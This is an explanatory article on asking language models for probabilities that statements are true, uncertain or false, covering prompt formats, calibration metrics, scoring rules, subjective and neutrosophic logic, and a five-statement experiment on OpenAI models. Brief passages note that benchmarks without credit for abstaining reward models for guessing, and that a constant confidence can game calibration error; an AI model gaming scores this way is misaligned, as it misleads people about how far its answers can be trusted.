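# Asking language models for the probabilities that a statement is true, uncertain or false

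## What the model is asked to do, and how its answer is judged

A large language model is a program that writes text one short piece at a time, using patterns it learned from a very large body of text. Its replies can sound sure and still be wrong, so researchers and users often ask for a probability as well as an answer. In forced allocation, the prompt names three states of a statement, true (T), uncertain (I, for "indeterminate") and false (F), and the model must divide a total probability of 1 among them. Other prompts let the probabilities add up to any total, offer only true and false, or ask for a description in words. The choice of prompt matters because the same model can give quite different numbers for the same statement, and because researchers can check only some kinds of reply against the facts.

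### One statement, four requests

*Breaking the Chains of Probability* (Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, 2026) tests four OpenAI models on five awkward sentences, including "The number of stars in the universe is even". The forced-allocation prompt tells the model to act as a probabilistic classifier and give three probabilities that total exactly 1: that the statement is true (T), that its truth value is unknown or undetermined (I), and that it is false (F). Some invented replies that would follow this instruction are (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), (0, 1, 0), and (0.5, 0, 0.5), which treats the matter as a coin toss.

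In independent scoring, the three scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. The prompt tells the model that it is an expert in neutrosophic logic, Smarandache's system for giving every statement separate degrees of truth, indeterminacy and falsity. Each score runs from 0 to 1, so the total can be anything from 0 to 3, and (0.5, 1, 0.5) is an allowed reply. A total above 1 is an excess sum, which Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache call "hyper-truth". Five sixths of all possible triples have an excess sum, not one half as they state, because the triples that total 1 or less fill a corner of the unit cube of possible triples, and that corner has a volume of 1/6. A model picking its three scores at random would therefore usually produce an excess sum.

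The two prompts also word the question differently. The forced allocation prompt asks for the *probability* that the statement is true, while the independent scoring prompt asks *to what degree* it is true. A person could sensibly answer those questions differently even without a rule about totals. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache hold that their design isolates the effect of the constraint because both prompts request the same three-number format, but the changes in role and question weaken that claim.

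In the simpler true/false format, the model gives probabilities for "yes" and "no" that must total 1. For the stars, the natural reply is 0.5 and 0.5. The model has no "uncertain" option, so Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache calculate a value for uncertainty afterwards from the Shannon entropy of the pair, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the probability of "yes". The formula gives 1 when p is 0.5, about 0.47 when p is 0.9, and 0 when p is 0 or 1. Mason (2026) points out in *From Scalars to Tensors* that adding this value to the pair makes the total exceed 1 by arithmetic alone unless p is exactly 0 or 1.

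A free-text report needs no numbers. In the simplest version, Mason asked the model only to identify any limitations, uncertainties or difficulties in deciding whether the statement is true or false. For the statement that the number of stars in the universe is even, a reply might mention that nobody can count them, that "the universe" could mean the observable part or all of it, and that "even" has no clear meaning if the number is infinite. Mistral Medium 3.1 raised all of these points when Mason asked for scores and a list of limits together.

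Most research on model confidence uses a different format from these four. It asks the model a question with a known answer and has it give its best guess and a single probability that the guess is correct.

### Where the numbers come from

A stated probability is a number that the model writes in its reply, such as "0.8". Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) introduced the idea as "verbalized probability" in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to add these numbers to its arithmetic answers.

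A language model computes token probabilities internally as it generates text. A token is a word or part of one, and the model chooses each token from a fixed list, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*. At each step, the model computes a raw score for every token on the list. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a simplified example with three candidates to follow "The dog chased". Raw scores of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car" become probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099.

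Softmax makes the probabilities of rival candidates for a single position in the text sum to 1. When the model is about to write its score for T, the candidates include "0", "1" and every other token on the list. After the model has written 0.5, it moves to a new position with a new set of candidates, and nothing in the output layer adds up the three finished scores. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache are therefore wrong to blame softmax for making truth, uncertainty and falsity compete. In forced allocation, the three scores sum to 1 because the prompt requires it. The OpenAI models wrote scores that summed to more than 1 with softmax in place, so models don't need a new kind of output layer to report conflict, although Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache suggest they might.

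Researchers can also use token probabilities to measure a model's confidence in a statement. They ask the model whether the statement is true or false and take the probability that the next word is "True". Some probability always goes to other words, so Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, divide the probability of "True" by the sum of the probabilities of "True" and "False". If "True" has 0.30 and "False" has 0.20, the result is 0.60.

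This makes the two answers to one question total 1, but it doesn't constrain the answers to separate questions. Matta and colleagues drew 16 replies from one of Alibaba's Qwen models to each of 1,500 factual questions and measured its confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer to a question can be right, so the confidences should total no more than 1. The totals differed from 1 by an average of 4.1 with token probabilities and 5.1 with stated probabilities. Since no total can be below 0, averages this large must come from totals far above 1.

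Token probabilities, like stated ones, are not a fixed property of the model. Li, He and Li (2026) write in *Beyond Calibration* that "an LLM has no single probability for an answer." In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five open models the same and changed only the text before them. The average token probability of the answers was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them.

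Researchers often can't choose between the two measures, because the company running the model doesn't release token probabilities. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that OpenAI's GPT models still returned them, Anthropic's Claude models never had, and Google had withdrawn them with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Which statements have an answer

Marking a reply requires an answer key, which is a record of which statements are true. Such keys exist for only some kinds of statement.

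| Kind of statement | Example | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly true | 2 + 2 = 4 | Yes |
| Plainly false | 2 + 2 = 5 | Yes |
| Unknown to the model | A birth date in a parish register the model never saw | Yes |
| Unknowable in practice | The number of stars in the universe is even | No |
| Vague | John is 1.75 metres tall, therefore John is tall | Only if researchers choose a cut-off |
| Paradoxical | This sentence is false | No consistent answer of true or false |
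| Morally contested | Lying to save a life is both right and wrong | None that all sides accept |
| About the future | It will rain in New York tomorrow | Not until the day has passed |

Whether a fact is "unknown to the model" depends on the particular model. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) collected questions that a model answered correctly at one stage of its training and wrongly at another, although the facts had not changed in between.

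The rain statement can also change from a prediction to a claim about the past. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache ran their prompts on 30 April 2026, so "tomorrow" meant 1 May, and they advise anyone repeating the work to ask whether it rained in New York on that date. Answers to the new wording can be scored immediately against the weather record. But a model may or may not have seen that record, so the repeat would no longer test what the original did.

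Only one of their five statements, the one about rain, can eventually be checked against a known answer. For the other four, researchers can check whether a model's replies are stable, consistent with each other and useful to a reader, but not whether the probabilities were right. This is a problem because trustworthy probabilities are most useful where nobody can look up the answer. Lin and colleagues gave economic forecasts and open problems in science as examples.

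### Scoring answers against a key

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that claims it assigns 70% turn out true 70% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to assign more confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. A model can have either without the other, as the table illustrates with ten invented answers and the model's stated probability that each is right. The last column gives the penalty if the stated probability had always been 0.6, the model's overall accuracy.

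| Answer | Stated probability | Result | Squared error | Squared error at a constant 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.9 | wrong | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.5 | right | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.5 | wrong | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.2 | right | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.2 | wrong | 0.04 | 0.36 |
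| 10 | 0.2 | wrong | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Average | 0.61 | 6 of 10 right | 0.207 | 0.240 |

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after the researcher sorts answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in a bin, N the total number of answers, acc_b the share of the bin's answers that are right, and conf_b the bin's average confidence. The five answers at 0.9 were right 80% of the time, a gap of 0.1. The two at 0.5 were right half the time, a gap of 0. The three at 0.2 were right a third of the time, a gap of 0.133. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.133 = 0.09, where a perfect score is 0. The result depends on how the answers are binned. If all ten were in one bin, the average confidence would be 0.61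 and the accuracy 0.60, giving an ECE of 0.01.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of these bets that win, with ties counting as half. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 14 pairs, the two tie in 7, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 3, so AUROC is (14 + 3.5) / 24 = 0.73. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

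**The Brier score** is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and the model in the table scores 0.207. Answer 5, a confident mistake, accounts for well over a third of the total penalty. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster does best on average by reporting its real estimate. If the true chance of being right is p and the model states c, the expected penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)², which is smallest when c = p.

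Now suppose the model had stated 0.6 for every answer. All ten answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so ECE is 0. All 24 pairs are ties, so AUROC is 0.5. The model is perfectly calibrated by this measure, but its confidence no longer gives a reason to trust one answer over another. Matta and colleagues prove that a constant equal to average accuracy always has zero calibration error on the questions used to compute that average. It may be badly off on other sets of questions. On the four wrong answers alone, for example, accuracy is 0, so the constant 0.6 is off by 0.6.

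The Brier score gets worse under this trick, rising from 0.207 to 0.240. The score equals the squared calibration gap, minus the resolution (how far the accuracy of each bin lies from the overall accuracy), plus a term for how unpredictable the outcomes are. For the table, that is 0.010 − 0.043 + 0.240 = 0.207. The constant reduces both the small calibration gap and the larger resolution term to zero, which leaves 0.240.

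Real models come close to this. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared two signals from small Qwen models on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. One was confidence that the models stated by picking a label such as "fairly confident", which the researchers turned into a probability. The other was agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. Stated confidence stayed close to the overall accuracy, so it had half the resolution of agreement and a worse Brier score, 0.171 against 0.147. Its ECE was better, 0.033 against 0.068, so a researcher who looked at ECE alone would have picked the less informative signal.

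All of these scores take one probability and one outcome. A true/false pair supplies the probability directly. With forced allocation, researchers can score a reply of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) only after they decide what outcome would make "uncertain" the right answer. Independent scores such as (0.5, 1, 0.5) are not probabilities of exclusive events. Researchers can divide each by their total to get (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), but the model never stated those figures. A reader or another model must turn a free-text report into a number before its calibration can be measured.

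## What "uncertain" can mean, and how a three-way answer can be scored

Dividing a probability of 1 among several states makes sense only if exactly one of them must hold, as with the six faces of a die. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache's forced-allocation prompt describes true, uncertain and false as "mutually exclusive categories", but it defines "uncertain" as the probability that the truth value is "unknown or undetermined". A statement can be true without anybody knowing it, so under this definition it can be both true and uncertain.

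### Why the three options overlap

Suppose that the universe contains a finite number of stars. The statement that this number is even is then either true or false, but nobody can count the stars to find out which. Someone who considers the options one at a time might reasonably give a probability of 0.5 that the statement is true, 0.5 that it is false, and 1 that its truth value is unknown. These probabilities add up to 2 without contradiction, because a total of 1 is required only for states that exclude one another. "True" and "false" exclude each other, but the truth value is unknown in either case.

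As (T, I, F), these numbers are (0.5, 1, 0.5), which add up to 2, an excess sum. A model's scores for the star statement can therefore have an excess sum and still follow ordinary probability theory, as long as they represent probabilities of overlapping states.

The phrase "unknown or undetermined" also combines two ideas. "Unknown" describes what somebody knows about a statement, while "undetermined" can describe the statement itself. In *Uncertainty Theories, Degrees of Truth and Epistemic States*, Dubois (2011) defines an agent as uncertain about a proposition if it does not know the proposition's truth value. This can happen because the matter is random, information is missing, or reports conflict. The proposition does not need a third truth value in any of these cases.

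*On degrees of truth, partial ignorance and contradiction* goes further and argues that ignorance cannot work as a truth value, because the labels of a compound statement's parts don't determine whether the compound is unknown. For example, "the number of stars is even" and "the number of stars is odd" are both unknown. "The number is even or the number is odd" is certain, but "the number is even or the number is even" is still unknown. Both compounds join two unknown statements with "or", so no rule based only on the label "unknown" can get both right.

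### Three meanings that remove the overlap

One solution is to reserve "uncertain" for statements that are neither true nor false, a state that three-valued logic adds to the usual two. Boem and Bonzio connect this idea with the old puzzle of whether a statement about tomorrow's sea battle is already true or false today. The logician Jan Łukasiewicz discussed a third truth value for such statements, and Boem and Bonzio note that early logics of this kind treated indeterminacy as a feature of the world, not as a gap in knowledge. With this meaning, T, I and F are ordinary probabilities of three exclusive outcomes. For the star statement, I should be almost zero, since the number of stars is even or odd whether or not anyone knows which. Any probability given to I would be the chance that "even" doesn't apply, for instance because there are infinitely many stars.

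Another solution, used in Dempster–Shafer theory, is to treat I as belief that the evidence has not yet committed to either side. The theory, developed by the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, allows someone to assign probability to a set of outcomes without dividing it among the members (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026, *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*). Here the set is {true, false}, and I is the probability that the evidence leaves undivided between them, so "uncertain" is no longer a third possible outcome. Subjective logic, a related system, calls the three numbers belief (b), uncertainty (u) and disbelief (d), and requires that b + d + u = 1.

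The third option can also be a verdict on a body of evidence. In some fact-checking tasks, a checker reads a set of documents and decides whether they support a claim, refute it or do not contain enough evidence. The checker can give only one verdict, so the three are mutually exclusive even though the claim itself is true or false. T, I and F are then the model's probabilities for the three verdicts, and they depend on which documents the checker has and how strict the checker is. If ten good documents support the claim and ten refute it, "not enough evidence" hardly fits, so the instructions have to specify which verdict applies when evidence conflicts.

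The choice of meaning changes what a sensible model should reply:

| Meaning of "uncertain" | The number of stars is even | It will rain tomorrow, when a reliable forecast gives 30% | This sentence is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement has no truth value | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | (0.3, 0, 0.7), or (0, 1, 0) if statements about the future have no truth value yet | (0, 1, 0) |
| The evidence leaves belief uncommitted | (0, 1, 0) | Close to (0.3, 0, 0.7) | No suitable reply, because the method assumes the statement is true or false |
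| There is not enough evidence for a verdict | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0), although more evidence would not help |

For the stars, the right value of I is 0 or 1, depending on what "uncertain" means. The four OpenAI models gave an average of 0.48 under forced allocation, about halfway between the two. The rain column shows a different problem, because anyone who holds that statements about the future have no truth value yet must reply (0, 1, 0) whether the chance of rain is 5% or 95%, and that reply contains no forecast.

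### Turning three numbers into one probability

Suppose a model replies (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), and a reader needs to know how likely the statement is to be true. If I is uncommitted belief, subjective logic provides a method. It uses a fourth number, the base rate a, which is the probability of truth before any evidence comes in. The formula, which Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou (2025), in *Subjective Logic Encodings*, use to turn people's labels into probabilities, is

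P(true) = b + u × a.

With a base rate of 0.5, this gives 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45. Discarding I and rescaling the other two numbers instead gives 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.40. This divides the uncommitted half between "true" and "false" in the ratio 2 to 3, as if the missing evidence would favour "false" as strongly as the existing evidence does.

The base rate matters more than the choice between those two methods. For a statement about rain in a city where it rains on 30% of days, the same reply gives 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35. As the base rate rises from 0 to 1, the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.7. In Dempster–Shafer theory, these limits are the lower and upper probabilities of truth. The forced-allocation prompt doesn't request a base rate, so the reader has to supply one or accept the whole range.

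Subjective logic also connects the three numbers to amounts of evidence. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, apply it to arguments that a system is safe. With r pieces of evidence for a claim and s against it,

b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W),

where W is usually 2 for a true/false claim and controls how quickly uncertainty shrinks as evidence arrives. Working backwards, (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) corresponds to 0.8 pieces of evidence for the statement and 1.2 against, which is very little.

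These formulas distinguish ignorance from a known fair chance. Someone with no evidence about a coin has r = s = 0, so their opinion that it will land heads is (0, 1, 0). Someone who has seen 499 heads and 499 tails has the opinion (0.499, 0.002, 0.499). With a base rate of 0.5, the probability of heads is 0.5 for both people, but new evidence would change the first person's probability much more. Seeing eight heads in a row would raise it to 0.9, while the second person's would rise only to 0.504.

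A true/false pair doesn't show this difference. Both people would report 0.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails, so Shannon entropy, which Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache use to calculate uncertainty from such a pair, is 1 for both. The same problem occurs at other probabilities. The opinions (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1) both give a probability of 0.9 and an entropy of 0.47, although the first leaves a fifth of its belief uncommitted and the second leaves none.

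Entropy measures how close a probability is to 0.5. The amount of evidence behind a probability can't be calculated from that probability alone, by entropy or any other formula. For the reply (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the derived pair is 0.45 and 0.55, which has an entropy of 0.99. A researcher who used entropy as the value of I would record 0.99, or almost complete uncertainty, which is about twice the 0.5 in the model's reply.

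### What a score does to "uncertain"

A researcher can extend the Brier score to three states by adding up the squared differences between each state's probability and its outcome, which is 1 for the state that occurs and 0 for the other two. For a true/false forecast, this version gives twice the one-probability score, because the same error appears under both "true" and "false".

If the statement turns out to be true, the reply (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) has a penalty of (0.2 − 1)² + 0.5² + 0.3² = 0.98. If it turns out to be false, the penalty is 0.2² + 0.5² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.78. The table compares this reply with others. Its last column applies only if the rules allow "uncertain" as an outcome.

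| Reply (T, I, F) | Penalty if "true" occurs | Penalty if "false" occurs | Penalty if "uncertain" occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| (0.45, 0, 0.55), with I split equally | 0.605 | 0.405 | 1.505 |
| (0.4, 0, 0.6), with I discarded | 0.72 | 0.32 | 1.52 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |

When only "true" or "false" can occur, splitting I equally between T and F lowers the penalty by 0.375 in both cases. The same split lowers the penalty for every reply with I above zero. If "true" occurs, the original penalty is (I + F)² + I² + F², because 1 − T equals I + F. After the split it is 2(F + I/2)², which is lower by 1.5 × I². The reduction is the same if "false" occurs. A model therefore always scores best by putting nothing on "uncertain", whatever probability it gives to the statement being true.

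An answer of (0, 1, 0), which expresses complete ignorance, gets a penalty of 2, the same as an answer that gives a true statement a probability of 1 of being false. Under the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the state that occurred. For (0, 1, 0) that probability is 0, so the penalty is infinite.

The result changes if the resolution rule allows "uncertain" as an outcome. Suppose a fact-checker will choose between "supported", "not enough evidence" and "refuted", and the real chances of these verdicts are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Honestly reporting those probabilities gives an expected penalty of 0.62, the lowest possible. Splitting the 0.5 equally between the other two verdicts raises it to 0.995. But the score now measures how well the model predicts the fact-checker, who may say "not enough evidence" about a claim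 that is true. Some questions have a third option that can be scored without such a judge, such as "none of the above" in a list of possible answers.

### Paying a fixed amount for "I don't know"

Researchers can also give "uncertain" a fixed payoff that doesn't depend on the outcome. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) recommends this for the standard tests, or benchmarks, that developers use to compare models. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold that the instructions state openly. If the model's chance of being right is c, its expected score for answering is

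c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t).

This is above 0 exactly when c is greater than t. An error loses 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75, and 9 points at 0.9.

With t = 0, errors carry no penalty and the test becomes ordinary right-or-wrong grading. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right then has a higher expected score than "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded this way, with no credit for "I don't know". Training models to do well on such tests therefore rewards guessing.

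For a true/false statement, a threshold of 0.5 or lower never makes "I don't know" the better response, because one of the two answers always has a probability of at least 0.5. For the model that gives 0.45 to "true" and 0.55 to "false", answering "false" at t = 0.5 has an expected score of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, so the model should answer. At t = 0.75, the expected score is 0.55 − 3 × 0.45 = −0.80, so the model should respond "I don't know".

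Fixed payoffs reveal whether a model's confidence is above a threshold, but they don't reward it for reporting a full set of probabilities. Suppose a researcher scored a forced-allocation reply by weighting the payoffs by its three numbers. With t = 0.75, each unit on "true" would have an expected value of −1.20, each unit on "uncertain" 0, and each unit on "false" −0.80. The best reply would put everything on "uncertain", (0, 1, 0). The same reply would be best for every statement on which the model's confidence was below 75%, whether it had no information or had information showing that the chances were even. Absorption, the habit of giving (0, 1, 0) to different kinds of uncertain statement, can therefore be the best strategy under this score.

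A fixed penalty for answering "uncertain" can keep more information if the researcher combines it with the Brier score. Assigning 0.5 to both "true" and "false" always gives a Brier penalty of 0.5, so the penalty for "uncertain" must be lower than that for a model to benefit from choosing it. If the penalty is 0.32, a model that gives the statement a probability p of being true expects a penalty of 2p(1 − p) when it reports p, and does better to answer "uncertain" when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. Outside that range, it still gets the best expected score by reporting p.

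### Rewarding an honest range

Neither method rewards a model for reporting exactly how much of its belief is uncommitted. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) studies a general form of this problem, in which a forecaster holds a set of probabilities, such as 50% to 70% for rain, instead of a single one. The reply (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) is a forecast of this kind if the middle number, I, is uncommitted belief, because it then puts the probability that the statement is true between 0.2 and 0.7.

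Singh and colleagues prove that no score based only on the report and the outcome can strictly reward honest ranges. They call a score proper if an honest report does at least as well as any other under every probability in the forecaster's set. The only proper scores give all forecasts the same result.

Under the Brier score, for example, forecasters who honestly report a 50%, 60% or 70% chance of rain expect penalties of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.42. A report of "50% to 70%" must have one fixed penalty if it rains and another if it stays dry, so its expected penalty is a straight-line function of the chance of rain. If that line matches the honest penalties at 50% and 70%, the expected penalty at 60% is 0.46. A forecaster who firmly believes in 60% could then reduce the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.46 by pretending to be unsure. Raising the line enough would prevent this, but then a forecaster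 whose real belief is the range 50% to 70% would expect a lower penalty at one end of it by reporting a single number.

Singh and colleagues get around the result by involving the person who will use the forecast. This decision-maker has some method of combining the probabilities in a range, such as averaging them or preparing for the worst. If the forecaster knows the method in advance and receives a share of the benefit from the decision, no dishonest report does better than an honest one. But some may do equally well. For example, a forecaster who knows that the decision-maker takes the average can report 60% instead of the full range and do just as well.

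The decision-maker can solve this by choosing the weighting at random. It announces only the odds of using each possible weighting and picks one after the forecast. If the forecast is a range from 50% to 70%, one draw might put a quarter of the weight on 50% and three quarters on 70%, giving 65%. Another might reverse the weights and give 55%. The forecaster can do best under every possible weighting only by reporting both ends of the range truthfully. The proof assumes that each probability leads the decision-maker to one best action, and that the forecaster uses the announced weightings to judge its own prospects. The second assumption may not be true of a language model. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for later work.

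Researchers can test ranges more loosely, without a proper score. Manchingal and colleagues trained several variants of a language model on the same data and took the lowest and highest probability that any variant gave to each answer. The system committed to an answer only if its lowest probability was above the highest probability of every alternative. Under this rule, the reply (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) would lead to no commitment, because the lowest probability of "false" is 0.3 and the highest probability of "true" is 0.7. Across multiple-choice tests with three models, the system committed on 73% to 91% of questions and was right on 89% to 98% of those. The ranges contained the observed accuracy in 24 of 30 confidence groups, but that result means little without the width of the ranges, because a range from 0 to 1 always contains the observed accuracy.

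### Letting the numbers add up to anything

All of these methods keep the total at 1. The best-known logic without that limit is Nuel Belnap's four-valued system, which records what sources have reported. Each statement gets two digits. The first is 1 if a source has called it true, and the second is 1 if a source has called it false. The possible pairs are (1, 0) for true, (0, 1) for false, (0, 0) for no information and (1, 1) for contradictory information. The total is therefore 0 when there is no information and 2 when the information is contradictory, which keeps the two cases separate.

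Rivieccio (2008) stresses in *Neutrosophic logics* that these values are "epistemic". A record of (1, 0) means that the statement is "at least true" on the information so far, and it becomes (1, 1) if a source later denies the statement. Ciucci and Dubois show that the system reduces to Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic when there are no contradictory reports, and to Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox when the sources are never silent.

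*On Ignorance and Contradiction Considered as Truth-Values* objects that Belnap's logic confuses truth values with states of information. The star example fits this objection, because Belnap's table for "or" assigns "no information" to a statement when both of its parts have that value. "The number of stars is even or odd" therefore comes out as unknown. Wansing and Belnap (2010) replied in *Generalized truth values*.

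Neutrosophic logic, the system behind the independent-scoring prompt, replaces Belnap's digits with degrees. Smarandache (2005), in *A Unifying Field in Logics*, justifies it partly with paradoxes. Fuzzy logic gives each statement one degree of truth, so a fully true statement has a falsity of 0. In neutrosophic logic, a paradox can have the value (1, i, 1), which means it is fully true and fully false, with some indeterminacy i.

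Rivieccio finds the system appealing but doubts that indeterminacy has a clear meaning, or that it can be independent of truth and falsity. The problems show up in negation. Smarandache's original rule subtracts each number from 1, so if nothing is known about a statement, (0, 1, 0), its negation is a complete contradiction, (1, 0, 1). A later rule swaps T and F but still subtracts I from 1. Rivieccio tests it on a vote with 5 people in favour, 2 undecided and 3 against, or (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The negation should have 3 in favour, 2 undecided and 5 against, but the rule gives (0.3, 0.8, 0.5), as if 16 people had voted. Swapping T and F and leaving I unchanged gives the expected answer.

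The original rule for "and" has a similar defect. It multiplies the two statements' corresponding numbers, so joining a true statement to a false one gives a falsity of 0 when it should be 1, as Imamura (2018) points out in *On the definition of neutrosophic logic*. Other versions avoid this, but Rivieccio shows that one of them, paraconsistent neutrosophic logic, allows exactly the same inferences as Belnap's logic. Rivieccio calls the indeterminacy number in that version "useless" for deciding what follows from what.

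These faults concern the rules for combining statements. Prompting a model for three scores on a single statement uses none of those rules, so it can still be a useful way to record the model's replies. We still have to define the scores, and Smarandache and Leyva-Vázquez (2026) do part of this in *(T, I, N, F) Neutrosophic Weak and Strong Paraconsistency*. They describe T as supporting evidence and F as contradicting evidence, and they count only T + F > 1 as a direct clash between the two. If the total passes 1 because of I, that shows only that the numbers are not normalized. So (0.5, 1, 0.5) contains no clash, even though its total is 2.

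Smarandache and Leyva-Vázquez set the limit at 1, but they say it should be 1 only if all the components depend on one another, 2 if two of them do, and 3 if all are independent. The independent-scoring prompt states in capital letters that the dimensions are independent, which would make the limit 3, and no reply can exceed that. They justify using 1 by saying that the prompts ask for separate judgments about a single proposition.

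Their main argument for dropping the sum rule is that probability cannot show strong evidence on both sides, because support for a claim automatically counts against its opposite. A probabilist can accept that the evidence conflicts and still keep the rule. Suppose one reliable witness says that a traffic light was red and an equally reliable one says that it was green. The light was not both colours at once, so the probability of red is 0.5. It would also be 0.5 with no witnesses, and somebody deciding whether to look for more evidence would want to know which case applies. A separate report about the witnesses can supply that information.

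Such a report can even use a total of 1. The witnesses have said only "red", only "green", both or neither, so someone unsure what they said could divide a probability of 1 among these four options. Smarandache and Leyva-Vázquez concede that the transferable belief model, a relative of Dempster–Shafer theory, can represent conflict, which it does by assigning part of the total to the conflict itself. A prompt could also have the model rate separately how strong the evidence is for a statement and how strong it is against. Both ratings could be 0.9, because neither would be the probability that the statement is true.

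## One budget or three separate scores: experiments on five hard statements

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache gave the same five statements to the same models under forced allocation, where the three scores must total 1, and under independent scoring. They expected forced allocation to lower uncertainty scores and to hide conflict between truth and falsity. Their averages support the expectation about conflict better than the one about uncertainty. Under forced allocation, falsity scores fell sharply on three statements, while uncertainty scores on four of the five stayed about as high as under independent scoring.

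### How the experiment worked

The researchers tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 30 April 2026, when all four were older OpenAI models. They used one statement for each kind of difficulty. "This sentence is false" represented paradox, the star statement ignorance, a statement about John's height vagueness, and one about rain in New York the future. For moral conflict, they used a sentence saying that a lie told to save an innocent person is "morally right and wrong at the same time".

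Each of the four models received each of the five statements five times under each of three prompts, for a total of 300 calls. Each prompt produced 100 replies, 20 for each statement. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, to 0.7, so the same prompt could produce different replies. All 300 replies were in the required format, and the whole run took less than six minutes.

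The third prompt used the true/false format. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache list a comparison of all three prompts among their contributions, but they report results for only two. The results of a third of the calls are therefore unreported, so readers can't tell whether the models gave "true" and "false" equal probabilities for the star statement when they had no "uncertain" option.

The researchers also expected that, under independent scoring, the moral statement would score high on both truth and falsity and have the most sums above 1. They expected the paradox to have high uncertainty, some truth and some falsity, and a "very high" rate of sums above 1. Their introduction illustrates this with T = 0.8, I = 0.9 and F = 0.7.

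### The average replies

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache report T and I under forced allocation but leave out F. The last column below calculates F as 1 − T − I, which assumes the models followed the instruction to make the three scores total 1. The researchers checked that each score was between 0 and 1 but don't mention checking the totals. The assumption is still reasonable, because Mason gave a similar instruction to models from five other companies and every reply totalled 1.

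| Statement | Independent T | Independent I | Independent F | Total | Forced T | Forced I | Forced F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paradox | 0.120 | 0.865 | 0.370 | 1.355 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| Stars | 0.160 | 0.865 | 0.280 | 1.305 | 0.231 | 0.482 | 0.287 |
| John's height | 0.562 | 0.345 | 0.242 | 1.150 | 0.450 | 0.305 | 0.245 |
| Lying | 0.605 | 0.530 | 0.470 | 1.605 | 0.338 | 0.515 | 0.147 |
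| Rain | 0.450 | 0.475 | 0.305 | 1.230 | 0.355 | 0.470 | 0.175 |

The lying statement had the highest T, the highest F and the largest total, as predicted. The paradox did not fit the prediction, because its average T was 0.12, far below the 0.8 in the illustration. Under forced allocation, its average T was zero to three decimal places, so practically every reply gave "true" a zero.

Replies to some statements varied so widely that these averages don't describe a typical reply. For the paradox, F had a mean of 0.370 and a standard deviation of 0.421, so some replies were close to 0 and others were very high. The star statement had a similar spread, with a mean of 0.280 and a standard deviation of 0.324. Replies about John's height, lying and rain varied much less. The article gives no standard deviations for forced allocation.

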